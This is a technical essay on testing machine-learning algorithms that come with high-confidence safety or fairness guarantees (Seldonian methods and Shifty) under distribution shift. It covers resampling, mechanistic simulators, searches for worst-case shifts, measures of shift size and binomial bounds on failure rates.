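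Step 5 guards against giving the method under test information that only the tester would have, a mistake that Morris and colleagues list. An algorithm has an unfair advantage if the tester gives it the exact training proportions when a user would have to estimate them. Morris and colleagues also warn against forcing each simulated dataset to match a target exactly. For example, drawing exactly 20% of every training set from group B removes some of the random variation under which the safety guarantee has to hold.

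Drawing with replacement matters too, because the proof assumes independent rows. If the tester drew 40,000 rows without replacement from a population of 48,842, the training sets would overlap so heavily that their averages would vary less than half as much as those of independent samples. The algorithm's margins would then be wider than necessary, which would make its failure rate look too low. When rows belong together, as with repeated measurements of one patient, the tester should draw all of a patient's rows together instead of resampling single rows.

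The Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for building and testing these algorithms, automates the version without a shift. For each trial, its "resample" option samples with replacement from the original dataset to create one of the same size, then runs the algorithm on growing fractions of the new dataset. By default, the toolkit evaluates the constraints with built-in functions, but users can supply their own. A function that applies the weights from step 6 would add a demographic shift.

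Reweighting can also produce a label shift, if y replaces t in the formula, or a covariate shift, if the weights depend only on x. For an outcome shift, generating new outcomes is often easier. *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (Schreck, Saadati and colleagues, 2023) describes a hybrid called a plasmode, which takes inputs from real rows and generates outcomes from a model the researcher chooses. The tester can then change the link between inputs and outcomes by changing that model, and calculate g from known probabilities. For example, a student with a 70% chance of reaching a GPA of 3.0 counts as 0.7 of an error if the model being tested predicts that the student will fall short.

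The drawback is that the link between inputs and outcomes is no longer real. Schreck and colleagues warn that the choice of outcome model can also determine which method performs best. If the tester generates outcomes with a logistic regression, a learning algorithm that fits logistic regressions has an advantage. *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (2023) compares plasmodes with simulation from written-down distributions, and notes that written-down distributions always perform best when their assumptions are correct. Resampling the inputs is worthwhile only if those assumptions would be wrong enough to matter, and the true distributions are usually unknown.

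### A mechanistic simulator

Neither kind of resampling works well when a model's decisions affect what happens next. A record of past insulin doses does not show how the patient would have responded to other doses. A mechanistic simulator can calculate that response from equations for the underlying process.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on diabetes treatment uses simglucose, an open-source approximation of the type of simulator used in the *Science* paper. A physician proposes a range of settings for the calculator that sets the insulin dose before meals, and the algorithm looks for a better, narrower range. The simulator computes the patient's blood sugar every three minutes. Each day's score is lower the more blood sugar falls below target. A new range is unsafe if its average score is lower than that of the physician's range.

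No formula gives either average, so both have to be estimated by simulation. The toolkit's developers simulated 5,000 days under the physician's range and fixed the average score, about −5.4, as the limit. They then simulated 2,000 days to judge each range the algorithm returned. The constraint function g is −5.4 minus the new range's average score, and both parts contain some error. Any error in the −5.4 affects all trials in the same direction, so running more trials would not remove it.

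To add a shift, the tester generates the training days under one set of conditions and the evaluation days under another. In this example, each main meal has a 95% chance of taking place and each snack a 30% chance. The evaluation days could have more snacks, larger meals or a patient with a different metabolism. If the limit "worse than the physician's range" is meant to apply in deployment, the tester has to simulate the physician's range again under the new conditions.

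How realistic such a test is depends on the simulator's equations, and the developers caution that simglucose may not be precisely realistic. It offers thirty virtual patients, but many reached impossible blood sugar levels within hours under every reasonable setting, so the developers chose one whose levels were less volatile. This makes the experiment workable but leaves out patients who may be harder to treat safely. Computing time also limits the test. Running 100 trials at each of ten data sizes returns up to 1,000 ranges, and judging them takes up to two million simulated days. Each additional deployment condition could require as many again.

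### Searching for the worst deployment distribution

When the shift set contains a range of distributions, a model can be safe on some and unsafe on others. A worst-case test counts a model as a failure if it is unsafe on any distribution in the set, so each returned model needs its own search for such a distribution.

When a limit applies to a single average, such as the error rate, the worst mix of two groups is at one end of the range, because the average changes in a straight line as one group grows. A gap between two rates can instead be largest between the ends. Suppose a model makes favourable predictions for 60% of people in the north and 20% in the south, regardless of their fairness group. Group A makes up 80% of the north and 20% of the south, and everyone else belongs to group B. If the north's share of the population can range from 10% to 90%, the gap between A and B is about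 11 percentage points at either end and 24 points when the share is half. With a limit of 15 points, a tester who checked only the two ends would record this model as safe, although it is unsafe whenever the north has between about 15% and 85% of the population.

With two groups, a grid in steps of one percentage point requires at most 101 calculations. With five groups, the same steps produce about 4.6 million mixes for every model in every trial, so testers use an optimiser instead. If the optimiser stops short of the maximum, it can miss an unsafe mix and make the algorithm look safer than it is. It cannot make a safe model look unsafe, as long as g is exact for each mix it tries.

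Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, measured how much the choice of method can matter when searching for the shift that causes the most error. They trained a classifier on artificially generated faces, so they could generate new images under any shift and measure the true accuracy. Both searches could adjust 31 parameters that controlled how often attributes such as baldness occurred in different groups of people, with the same limit on the overall size of the shift. One search applied a general-purpose optimiser to a reweighted estimate of the error. The other approximated the error with a quadratic function, which is easier to maximise.

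The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2%. Over 100 simulations, the first search found shifts that reduced it by 2.2 percentage points on average, and the second found shifts that reduced it by 3.8. The second search found the more damaging shift in 96% of cases. A tester who had only the first would have understated the possible loss by at least two-fifths. Random sampling is a poor substitute for a search. In one example, none of 400 random shifts of the same size was as damaging as the one the quadratic method found. However, the quadratic approximation is reliable only for small shifts.

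The first search also made the opposite mistake, estimating accuracy under its chosen shifts at 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%. Thams and colleagues suggest that the optimiser tended to select shifts where the reweighted estimate was especially noisy. A search over a finite sample can therefore exaggerate the harm of the shift it picks and still miss a worse one. Generating fresh data under the chosen shift corrects the exaggeration, but finding the missed shift requires a better search. Before relying on an optimiser, a tester can try it on a model whose worst mix is already known, such as the one in the north–south example.

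A worst-case count, which records a failure if the model fails under any deployment, is also stricter than some guarantees. Suppose an algorithm returns a model that fails under deployment 1 in 4% of trials and one that fails under deployment 2 in a different 4%. The algorithm meets δ = 0.05 for each deployment, but 8% of trials produce a model that fails under one of them. Shifty's proof covers the worst-case count. For a method whose guarantee applies to each deployment separately, the tester should calculate a failure rate for each deployment and report the highest.

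### Misjudging models near the limit

A tester who estimates g from a finite test set can mislabel a safe model as unsafe, or the reverse, when the true g is close to zero. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10% and a model's true error rate is 9.8%, so that g = −0.002 and the model is safe. On a test set of 10,000 people, the measured error rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so it exceeds 10% about a quarter of the time. A model with a true error rate of 10.2% has a similar chance of looking safe.

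These mistakes tend to inflate the measured failure rate, because a high-confidence algorithm returns far more safe models than unsafe ones. If 1,000 trials return 970 models with an error rate of 9.8% and 30 with a rate of 10.2%, the true failure rate is 3%. If each model is tested on a separate set of 10,000 people, the tester would expect to record about 265 failures, a rate of 26.5%, and would wrongly conclude that the algorithm had exceeded its permitted failure rate of δ = 0.05. With a million people in each test set, the standard error would fall to 0.03 percentage points and such mistakes would almost disappear.

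Models often end up close to the limit because accuracy and safety conflict, and the algorithm can leave a smaller margin when it has more training data. A test set no larger than the held-out sample has about as much random error as the safety test, while one 100 times as large has a tenth of that error. In the UMass experiment, 6.5 million points give the estimated MSE a standard error of roughly 0.0007 for models near the lower limit of 1.25.

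Statisticians call this arrangement nested simulation, with trials on the outside and evaluation points on the inside. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) notes that too few outer samples lead to high variance and too few inner samples to bias. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) gives a theorem under which the main part of the bias is inversely proportional to the number of inner samples. Once the test set is reasonably large, using ten times as many evaluation points should therefore cut the bias to about a tenth, while running more trials would leave it unchanged.

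Not every model needs the extra points. The 2020 paper describes an earlier method by Broadie and colleagues that keeps adding inner samples to the case whose estimate is closest to the threshold, relative to its estimation error. A tester could likewise start with a moderate test set for each model, then generate more data only for models whose estimated g is within a few standard errors of zero.

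If every trial uses the same test set, and that set happens to contain unusually difficult cases, all the models will look worse and averaging over many trials will not remove the error. Using a new test set for each trial avoids this, as does using one so large that its error is negligible.

### What a resampled population leaves out

Treating a dataset as the population removes this kind of error by definition, since the tester calculates g over every row. But the result then applies only to that population, which Morris and colleagues describe as an infinite one with exactly the characteristics of the dataset. If chance alone produced a small difference between men and women in the original sample, that difference is real in the simulated population.

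The learner also sees much of the population it will later be judged on. When a tester draws 50,000 rows with replacement from a population of 48,842, the size of the Adult dataset, the expected share of people who appear at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/48,842)^50,000 ≈ 64%

Suppose a flexible model memorises everyone it has seen and errs on 25% of people it has not. Its error rate over the whole population is about 9%, which would satisfy a limit of 10%. This is a valid test of the guarantee, because the training rows are independent draws from the same population used to define g. But the 9% figure is badly misleading as evidence about new people, for whom the error rate would be 25%.

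Smaller training sets reduce the overlap. A draw of 5,000 rows would include only about 10% of the same population. Schreck and colleagues found that studies of one dataset with 49,653 people had resampled from 1,000 to 30,000 rows, and they saw no explicit justification for a particular size in the plasmode literature.

Another option is to split the dataset first, drawing training sets from one part and evaluating models on the other. This shows how the models perform on people they have not seen, but the two parts differ by chance, and the guarantee does not cover that difference, so excess failures could come from the split rather than the algorithm. It makes sense to run both versions and report them separately, using the full population to test the guarantee and the split to check for memorisation.

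The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* resamples credit records of 1,000 people to test whether a loan model treats men and women alike. The experiment draws 50 datasets with replacement, runs the algorithm on 15 fractions of each, from 0.1% to 100%, and uses the original 1,000 records as the ground truth. At the largest size, each training set includes about 63% of the people on whom the model is evaluated. The tutorial acknowledges that this does not give the failure rate on the user's actual problem, but calls it a reasonable estimate. That is optimistic for such a small sample, because repeated draws add no information about borrowers who are missing from it.

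Shifts make the gaps more serious. Suppose a group has 20 people in the dataset and the tester raises its share to 50% in deployment. Each person then makes up 2.5% of the population, so one wrong prediction adds 2.5 percentage points to the population's "true" error rate. A model with a real error rate of 20% in that group would make at most one error on a random sample of 20 people about 7% of the time. If the dataset were such a sample, the group's "true" error rate in the simulation would be 5% or less, however many trials the tester ran. Reweighting also can't add a group that has no rows in the dataset.

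### Reusing random draws

Within each trial of the UMass experiment, each larger training set deliberately includes all the rows of the smaller ones, so the first 32 rows are the same at every size. This technique, called common random numbers, makes the curves smoother because a difference between two sizes comes from the added rows rather than from an entirely new draw. The toolkit does the same when it takes growing fractions of each resampled dataset.

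The technique does not make the estimated failure rate at any one size more precise, because each estimate still uses the same number of trials. It also makes neighbouring points on a curve tend to be too high or too low together, so failure rates above δ at four neighbouring sizes are weaker evidence than the same result from four separate experiments.

Common random numbers also help when comparing shifts. An ordinary Seldonian algorithm uses no information about the deployment distribution, so the tester can train it once per trial and evaluate the same model under every deployment. With five deployments and 1,000 trials, this takes 1,000 training runs instead of 5,000. The tester has to rerun Shifty whenever the declared shift set changes, because Shifty's safety test depends on that set, but can use the same training data each time.

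Different trials need independent draws. If several processors start from the same random state, they can produce copies of the same trial, and 1,000 recorded trials may contain far fewer distinct ones. Morris and colleagues recommend separate streams of random numbers for parallel work. They also advise saving the random state at the start of each trial so that the tester can rerun a failed trial and find out what went wrong.

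## Choosing the kind and size of the shift

A tester who knows the whole population can create almost any deployment distribution, including some so extreme that no useful model could stay safe. Test results therefore depend heavily on which shifts the tester chooses. Readers need to know how large the shifts were and why the tester thought them relevant.

### Inside and outside the declared set

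A safety guarantee covers only the deployment distributions in the declared shift set, Q. Testing shifts inside Q checks whether the guarantee holds as stated, and a failure rate clearly above δ points to a fault in the algorithm. Testing shifts outside Q shows how quickly protection disappears when the user has described deployment wrongly. A high failure rate there does not refute the guarantee, but it matters to any user who is unsure whether Q covers their deployment.

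For Shifty, a deployment distribution can fall outside Q because the shift is too large, as when a group grows beyond its stated interval, or because the shift is the wrong kind, as when the people within a group change. The two cases need separate series of tests, because if one series mixes them, readers cannot tell which one caused the failures.

A useful series of tests starts with no shift, increases the shift to the edge of Q, and then continues several steps beyond it. The unshifted point is a control, because a failure rate already above δ there cannot have been caused by the shift. Q has to stay the same throughout the series. If the tester widens Q to include each new deployment distribution, every test falls inside Q, and the series shows how the solution rate falls as the user asks for more protection. That is also useful, but it does not show what happens when the deployment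 distribution falls outside the Q the user chose.

The breakdown point is the smallest shift in the series at which the failure rate exceeds δ. The grade predictor described earlier has an error rate of 5% in group A and 20% in group B, and the overall limit is 10%. Group B makes up 20% of the training distribution, and the user declares that its share in deployment will be between 20% and 30%. The worst overall error rate in that range is 9.5%. With 100,000 held-out students and δ = 0.05, Shifty would pass this model in more than 99 of every 100 trials, assuming that candidate selection always chooses it.

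| Group B in deployment | Position | Error rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No shift | 8.0% | 0 |
| 25% | Inside Q | 8.75% | 0 |
| 30% | Edge of Q | 9.5% | 0 |
| 35% | Outside Q | 10.25% | Above 99% |
| 50% | Outside Q | 12.5% | Above 99% |

The breakdown point in this series is 35%, but with a finer series it would be just above a third. The failure rate jumps because the algorithm returns the same model every time. In most experiments the models differ between trials, so the failure rate climbs more gradually.

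The breakdown point applies only to the path the tester chose, and it can change with δ and the amount of training data. The failure rate may also fall again after the breakdown point, because a gap between two groups can be largest at an intermediate mix. The full failure-rate curve is therefore more informative than the breakdown point alone. The curve also has to be read alongside the solution rate, because an algorithm that rarely returns a model may never reach a breakdown point, however unsafe its models are.

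### Measuring the size of a shift

The tester can calculate the size of a demographic shift from each group's share of the training data, p, and its share of the deployment data, q. The importance weight of a group is w = q/p.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the changes in share, ignoring their signs:

d = ½ Σ |q − p|

The total variation distance, d, between the original and shifted distributions ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest change in the probability of any event. If d = 0.1, no event can become more than 10 percentage points more or less likely.

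An f-divergence averages a function of the weights over the training distribution:

D = Σ p·f(w)

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = ½|w − 1| gives the total variation distance again, f(w) = w ln w gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which equals the variance of the weights. Some definitions halve the chi-squared divergence, and *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses both versions, so a tester should print the formula next to the number.

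Two further measures show how hard the shift makes statistical estimation. The maximum importance weight is the largest value of q/p. The effective sample size of n weighted cases is roughly n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence defined without the factor of 1/2.

The first and last rows of this table come from the proportions Giguere and colleagues published for their known shifts. The middle row is the grade example with group B growing to half the population.

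| Shift | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared | Maximum weight | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: one sex falls from 32.4% to 15.0% | 0.174 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 1.26 | 88% |
| Grade example: group B grows from 20% to 50% | 0.300 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 2.5 | 64% |
| Brazilian students: one race grows from 0.6% to 30.0% | 0.294 | 0.93 | 14.5 | 50 | 6% |

On Adult, the two weights are 0.150/0.324 = 0.46 and 0.850/0.676 = 1.26. The average squared weight is 1.138, and 1/1.138 is 88%. On the student data, the group that grows has a weight of 0.300/0.006 = 50 and contributes 15 of the 15.5 in the average squared weight. A held-out sample of 5,000 students is then worth about 320. (The published 0.006 is a rounded figure, so the true weight could be anywhere from about 46 to 55.)

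The grade example and the student shift are almost the same size by total variation, but the grade example keeps ten times as much of the sample. Total variation measures how much probability moves, while chi-squared and the maximum weight also reflect how rare the growing group was in training. A tester who reported only total variation would hide the main difficulty in the student experiment.

The formula for effective sample size is only a guide, because it doesn't depend on what the tester is estimating. In the grade example it gives 64%, but the true figure for the error rate is about 44%, because the heavily weighted group also accounts for most of the errors.

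The measured size of a shift also depends on which variables the tester includes. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, study methods that predict during operation whether a robot or aircraft will break a safety rule. In one example, random noise in an aircraft's height has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the design data and 3.5 feet in deployment. The total variation distance is about 0.07 for a single reading, but at least 0.44 for 100 readings with independent noise. No calculation made from the readings can increase the distance, so a score that summarises the whole flight may shift far less than the full set of readings. This problem does not arise for a demographic shift, because only the group shares change and the distance between the old and new shares equals the distance between the complete distributions.

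### What the published intervals imply

For their unknown-shift tests, Giguere and colleagues built Q by widening each group's share of the training data into an interval, part of the way towards the full range from 0 to 1. A group with share p gets the interval from (1 − λ)p to (1 − λ)p + λ, where λ sets the amount of widening. They state that λ was 0.25 for Adult, which would let the smaller sex range from 24.3% to 49.3% of the population, but the interval they list is 16.2% to 66.1%, which implies λ = 0.5. The intervals for the student data match the stated λ of 0.3. The discrepancy does not make Shifty's results look better, since a wider set is harder to protect against.

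The method gives every group an interval of the same width, whatever its size. On the student data, the largest group can shrink by at most 30% of its share, while the smallest can become 150 times as common. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the formula rather than from any expected change in who applies to university.

The known-shift proportions also lie slightly outside these intervals. On Adult, the smaller sex falls to 15.0%, below the interval's lower limit of 16.2%. Among the students, the largest group falls to 60.0%, below its lower limit of 61.0%. The known-shift and unknown-shift tests were separate, so neither result is invalid. But the unknown-shift results do not cover the known shifts, which would have been good first points to test outside the intervals.

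The Adult intervals also show why a distance cannot replace Q. The set extends 0.16 from the training distribution in one direction and 0.34 in the other. The known shift, at a distance of 0.174, is outside the nearer edge, even though the farther edge is about twice as far from the training distribution.

### How a guarantee weakens with distance

Some methods come with a formula for the effect of a shift in the data. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system for small drones. A person watches recorded or simulated flights and stops any that become unsafe. The system then marks out a region of states similar to those where the person stopped a flight, and raises an alarm if a later flight enters it. Without a shift, the system misses at most a share ε of unsafe flights on average.

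If the system learned from N failures, and failures in deployment follow a distribution at total variation distance d from the original one, the miss rate is at most:

ε + N/(N+1)·(2d − d²)

The inequality sign in the published theorem is reversed, so the theorem gives an upper limit on coverage, but the argument supports a lower limit. With ε = 0.05, d = 0.05 and a large N, the corrected formula allows a miss rate of up to about 0.15, three times the original.

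The term 2d − d² comes from imagining that the new failure swaps places with an old one. Draws from two distributions at distance d can be paired so that they differ with probability d. The swap involves two such pairs, and the probability that at least one of them differs is 1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d².

A simpler argument gives a tighter limit here. The alarm region is fixed before the new flight, and a shift of distance d changes the probability of any fixed event by at most d. The miss rate is therefore at most ε + d, or 0.10 in the example.

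A designer can compensate by aiming for a lower miss rate on the original data, which requires more calibration data. For total variation, the adjustment that Zhao and colleagues use amounts to subtracting d from the allowed miss rate. By their formula, an allowed miss rate of 0.05 needs at least 19 calibration cases with no shift, 49 with d = 0.03 and 199 with d = 0.045. At d = 0.05 or above, no amount of data is enough, because a shift of that size could consist entirely of cases that the method misses.

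A Seldonian guarantee, by contrast, can fail abruptly under a small shift, so putting δ in place of ε in the formula would be a serious mistake. A small shift can change a miss rate among cases only a little, but a model counts as a failure as soon as g is above zero. Suppose an algorithm almost always returns a model with an error rate of 9.9%, under a limit of 10%. Moving 0.2% of the probability from cases the model gets right to cases it gets wrong raises the model's error rate to 10.1% and the algorithm's failure rate from almost 0 to almost 100%.

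A small distance limits the change in g. If g concerns the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as an error rate, a shift of distance d can raise that average by at most d. A user who wants protection from every shift within 0.05, including changes in outcomes, can therefore tighten a 10% limit on errors to 5% and run an ordinary Seldonian algorithm. Shifty can be less strict because its Q contains only changes in group proportions.

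### Why shifts of equal size can have unequal effects

Most shifts do far less harm than the distance allows. In the grade example, d is 0.30, but the error rate rises by only 4.5 percentage points, which is 0.30 times the 15-point difference between the groups' error rates. If the groups had equal error rates, the same shift would have no effect. Taturyan and colleagues base their definition of fairness on a similar relationship. They treat the gap between groups as a measure of how fast a model's overall rate of positive predictions changes with the population's make-up.

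The effect of a shift also depends on the constraint and the model. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives limits on how much a shift can widen a fairness gap. Suppose the share of people in one group who would repay a loan rises by 10 percentage points, while those who would repay and those who would not look the same to the lender's model as before. If the model accepts 90% of those who would repay and 10% of the others, the group's acceptance rate rises by 0.10 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 8 points. With a less accurate model that accepts 60% and 40%, it rises by only 2 points. Demographic parity compares acceptance rates between groups, so this shift can affect it more when the model is more accurate.

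Equalized odds compares acceptance rates separately among those who would repay and those who would not, and this kind of shift changes neither rate. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves this for any fixed classifier and gives the example of a hospital where a disease becomes more common in one demographic group. Someone who tested an equalized-odds constraint with such a shift would see no change in g, however large the shift.

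The direction of the shift in each group also matters. If repayment rises in both groups, both acceptance rates go up and the gap between them may barely change. If repayment rises in one group and falls in the other, the effects on the gap add together.

For covariate shift, Chen and colleagues show that a group's rate of positive predictions, β, can change by at most √(β(1 − β)·χ²), where χ² is the divergence measured on that group's inputs. For a given divergence, this bound is largest when the rate is 50%. With a divergence of 0.14, a rate of 50% could change by up to 19 percentage points and a rate of 5% by up to 8.

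In Feldman and colleagues' experiments, the effect of a shift depended heavily on which failures the training data contained. Simulated drones flew across a room with obstacles on both sides. The researchers varied how often flights started on each side, which changed how often the drones hit each set of obstacles. They built each warning system from 25 failures, aiming for a miss rate of 0.05, and tested it on five mixes of starting positions. When the training failures came equally from both sides, the miss rate stayed near 0.05 even if every deployment flight started on one side. When they came from one side only, the miss rate rose steeply as flights from the other side became common. A shift from an even mix to a single side is the same size as a shift from a single side to an even mix (a distance of 0.5), but only the second introduces a kind of failure absent from the training data.

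### Justifying the range

A tester can make the series realistic by comparing it with changes that have already happened. For a demographic shift, this means calculating how much group shares have differed between past years or between sites. The comparison should match the planned use. A university that will keep a model for three years needs to look at changes over three-year periods, which may be much larger than year-to-year changes.

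Past records rarely go back far enough to rule out a larger change. Suppose a university has records of nine separate changes and sets Q just wide enough to include them all. If the next change is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, it has a 10% chance of being the largest and falling outside Q. This risk adds to δ, so with δ = 0.05 the total probability of deploying an unsafe model could be as high as 15%. With nineteen past changes, the chance that the next is the largest would fall to 5%. A steady trend makes the problem worse, because each year is then likely to be further from the training data than the last.

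Researchers can also use records to choose which kind of shift to simulate. Chen and colleagues used about 1.6 million US census survey records from all fifty states between 2014 and 2018. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with fairness constraints that compared men and women. They used a statistical test to score how much each variable differed between two datasets.

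Between states, the inputs differed far more than the outcome, income. Race scored 0.255, sex and weekly hours 0.036 each, and class of worker 0.027, while income scored 0.0001. Within a state over time, income changed more than the inputs, scoring 0.1 while every input scored less than 0.01. A model that will move to another state therefore mainly needs tests with covariate shift, while one that will stay in the same state for several years needs tests in which the outcome changes.

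Chen and colleagues treat the change over time as a label shift. An outcome shift is also possible, since wage growth would push more people over a fixed $50,000 line even if their age, education and occupation stayed the same. Equalized odds can fail under an outcome shift but not under a label shift within groups, so a tester with similar records should simulate both.

They also applied models from one state to another, and models from 2014 to the same state in 2018, then compared the change in the demographic-parity gap with their theoretical limits. For the shift from 2014 to 2018, the limit was higher than the real change but of the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, it was useful only for some of the models' decision thresholds. Such limits can help a tester choose which shifts to test, but they are too loose to replace the tests.

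Even careful attempts to avoid a shift can produce one. Cauchois and colleagues describe new test sets that other researchers made for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Conformal prediction sets calibrated on the original data had an average coverage of 88% on the new CIFAR-10 images (target 95%) and 80% on the new ImageNet images (target 90%). If the smallest shift in a series of simulated shifts is larger than this unintended variation, the series leaves out the changes a user is most likely to meet.

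Where records are short or something new is about to happen, the range of shifts has to come from people who know the setting. An admissions office may know it will start recruiting in another region, and a hospital may know it is about to open a clinic for older patients. Experts can judge group shares or rates of test ordering much more easily than a chi-squared divergence, so the tester should ask for those and calculate the divergence from them. Experts should also give the range before seeing any results, because a range chosen afterwards can stop just short of the breakdown point.

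### Estimating a shift budget from the data

Cauchois and colleagues offer a way to set the size when no past shifts are available. They reason that future data may resemble some part of the present data, so a method should work on every sizeable part of it. For prediction sets, the procedure is:

1. Pick many random directions in the space of inputs. In one experiment, they used 5,000.
2. Along each direction, find the band of cases with the lowest coverage, considering only bands that contain at least a third of the data.
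3. Widen the prediction sets until coverage in that worst band reaches the target for 95% of the directions.
4. Calculate the divergence against which sets of that width give protection. This is the shift budget.

On the new image collections, this approach and two faster variants all gave higher coverage than the standard method without making the sets much larger. Cauchois and colleagues still call the method heuristic, and they name the right level of robustness as their most glaring open question. The data can show how the cases in them differ, but they give no direct information about how much the world will change.

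Another experiment by Cauchois and colleagues shows the difference between a budget and a breakdown point. On nine regression datasets, they reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs varied most. They used a reweighting strength of zero, then strengths that doubled from 0.02 to 0.64 in both directions, which is a good model for a graded series. The coverage of standard prediction sets often fell below the 95% target even under small shifts. The robust version, with a chi-squared budget of 0.01, had average coverage above 95% on five of the datasets, even though Cauchois and colleagues put the shifts on those datasets at between 0.02 and 3.65. Coverage could hold beyond the budget because the budget protects against the worst shift of its size, and these larger shifts were not the worst of theirs.

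They set the budget at roughly the median divergence of the shifts in the test. That is a reasonable way to test whether the method works with about the right budget, but it gives no evidence that a user could have chosen that budget in advance. To get that evidence, a tester would have to estimate the budget from the training data alone and then apply shifts chosen separately.

### Searching for damaging but plausible shifts

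Since size alone does not determine harm, a tester can set a maximum size and search for the most damaging shift within it. The search needs further limits to keep the result plausible. Thams and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses a disease partly from a laboratory test. The shift changes how often doctors order the test for healthy patients and for sick ones. With no limit on the change, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Their method therefore limits how far each search can move the shift's parameters.

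In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) have the user divide the variables into those whose distribution must stay the same, those whose distribution may shift, and the rest, which depend on the first two groups in the same way as before the shift. The user also chooses a share s of the data. The method then finds the subset of that size on which the model has the highest average loss, while keeping the distribution of the fixed variables unchanged.

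In the diagnosis example, the user could fix patients' ages and histories and let only whether a test is ordered vary. For each type of patient, the method uses machine learning to predict the model's loss with and without the test, then selects the cases with the highest predicted loss. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the inputs of a real diagnostic model shift, with s = 0.6, the worst part of the data had a very different age distribution from the original. When they let only test ordering shift, the ages stayed about the same. A hospital studying a change in clinical practice would learn little from the first search, because it describes a different set of patients.

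Selecting a share s of the data gives each selected case a weight of 1/s. With s = 0.6, the maximum weight is 1.67, the total variation distance is 0.4 and the effective sample size is 60% of the data. Allowing a weight of 50, as in the Brazilian student experiment, would require s = 0.02.

Thams and colleagues' parameters make it easier to set a realistic limit, because a tester can compare them with records. If hospitals order the test for between 10% and 25% of apparently healthy patients, the tester can use that range directly in the search. It is harder to say whether 60% is a realistic value of s. However, the search by Subbaswamy and colleagues can find harmful combinations of patients and practices that nobody thought to describe with a parameter.

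The tester can use either search to produce a graded series by running it at several limits, such as s = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and applying the worst shift found at each one. If the search works well, the breakdown point then applies to the most harmful plausible direction rather than one the tester happened to pick. The tester can repeat the search for every returned model or, if computing time is short, choose the shifts using a few typical models and apply the same shifts in every trial.

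A search cannot find problems that are absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department records, which cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care because some events there never happen in an emergency department. To test a model on a new kind of case, the tester needs new data or a simulator that can produce such cases.

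## Estimating the failure rate and comparing it with the stated confidence level

Each setting in a shift test (one combination of constraint, training-set size and deployment distribution) produces k failures in n trials. The observed failure rate, k/n, estimates the true failure rate, which is the share of trials that would fail if the number of trials were unlimited. The guarantee applies to the true rate, so a tester cannot simply check whether k/n is below δ.

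### What a count can rule out

If the trials are independent and the algorithm fails in each with the same probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution:

Pr(k failures) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. Suppose an algorithm with δ = 0.05 has a true failure rate of 10%. In 25 trials, it has a 7.2% chance of no failures and a 19.9% chance of exactly one. It therefore has a 27% chance of an observed rate of 4% or less, which would appear to meet the guarantee. An algorithm that does meet the guarantee can also appear to violate it. If its true rate is exactly 5%, it has a 36% chance of failing at least twice in 25 trials, an observed rate of 8% or more.

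An upper confidence bound shows how high the true rate could plausibly be. An algorithm with failure rate p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any failure rate above the upper bound would produce no failures in n trials less than 5% of the time. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

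| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The 95% in this table is the tester's confidence in the bound. It is separate from the algorithm's confidence level, 1 − δ, and would still be 95% for an algorithm with δ = 0.01.

Showing that a failure rate is below 5% takes at least 59 trials if none fails, 93 if one fails, 124 if two fail and 153 if three fail. Shifty's 25 trials at each training-set size were too few to show this at any single size, but the 250 in the *Science* paper's classification experiment and the 1,000 in the UMass tutorial were enough.

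The rule of three comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk ranged across the series from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. A limit of 12 in 100 corresponds to about 25 patients, which is also the number of trials in the Shifty experiments.

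When k of n trials fail, the exact 95% upper bound is the largest failure rate that would still produce k or fewer failures at least 5% of the time. It equals the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. One failure in 25 trials gives a bound of 17.6%.

### Why ordinary error bars vanish at zero

Many researchers calculate error bars from the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials. If no trial fails, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, however many trials were run.

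Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small language-model evaluations in which they knew the model's true success rate. With 100 questions per evaluation, 95% intervals based on the standard error contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and these intervals are less reliable for rates close to zero. If an algorithm's true failure rate is 5%, about 28% of 25-trial tests contain no failures, and the interval for each of those tests is a single point at zero, which excludes the true rate.

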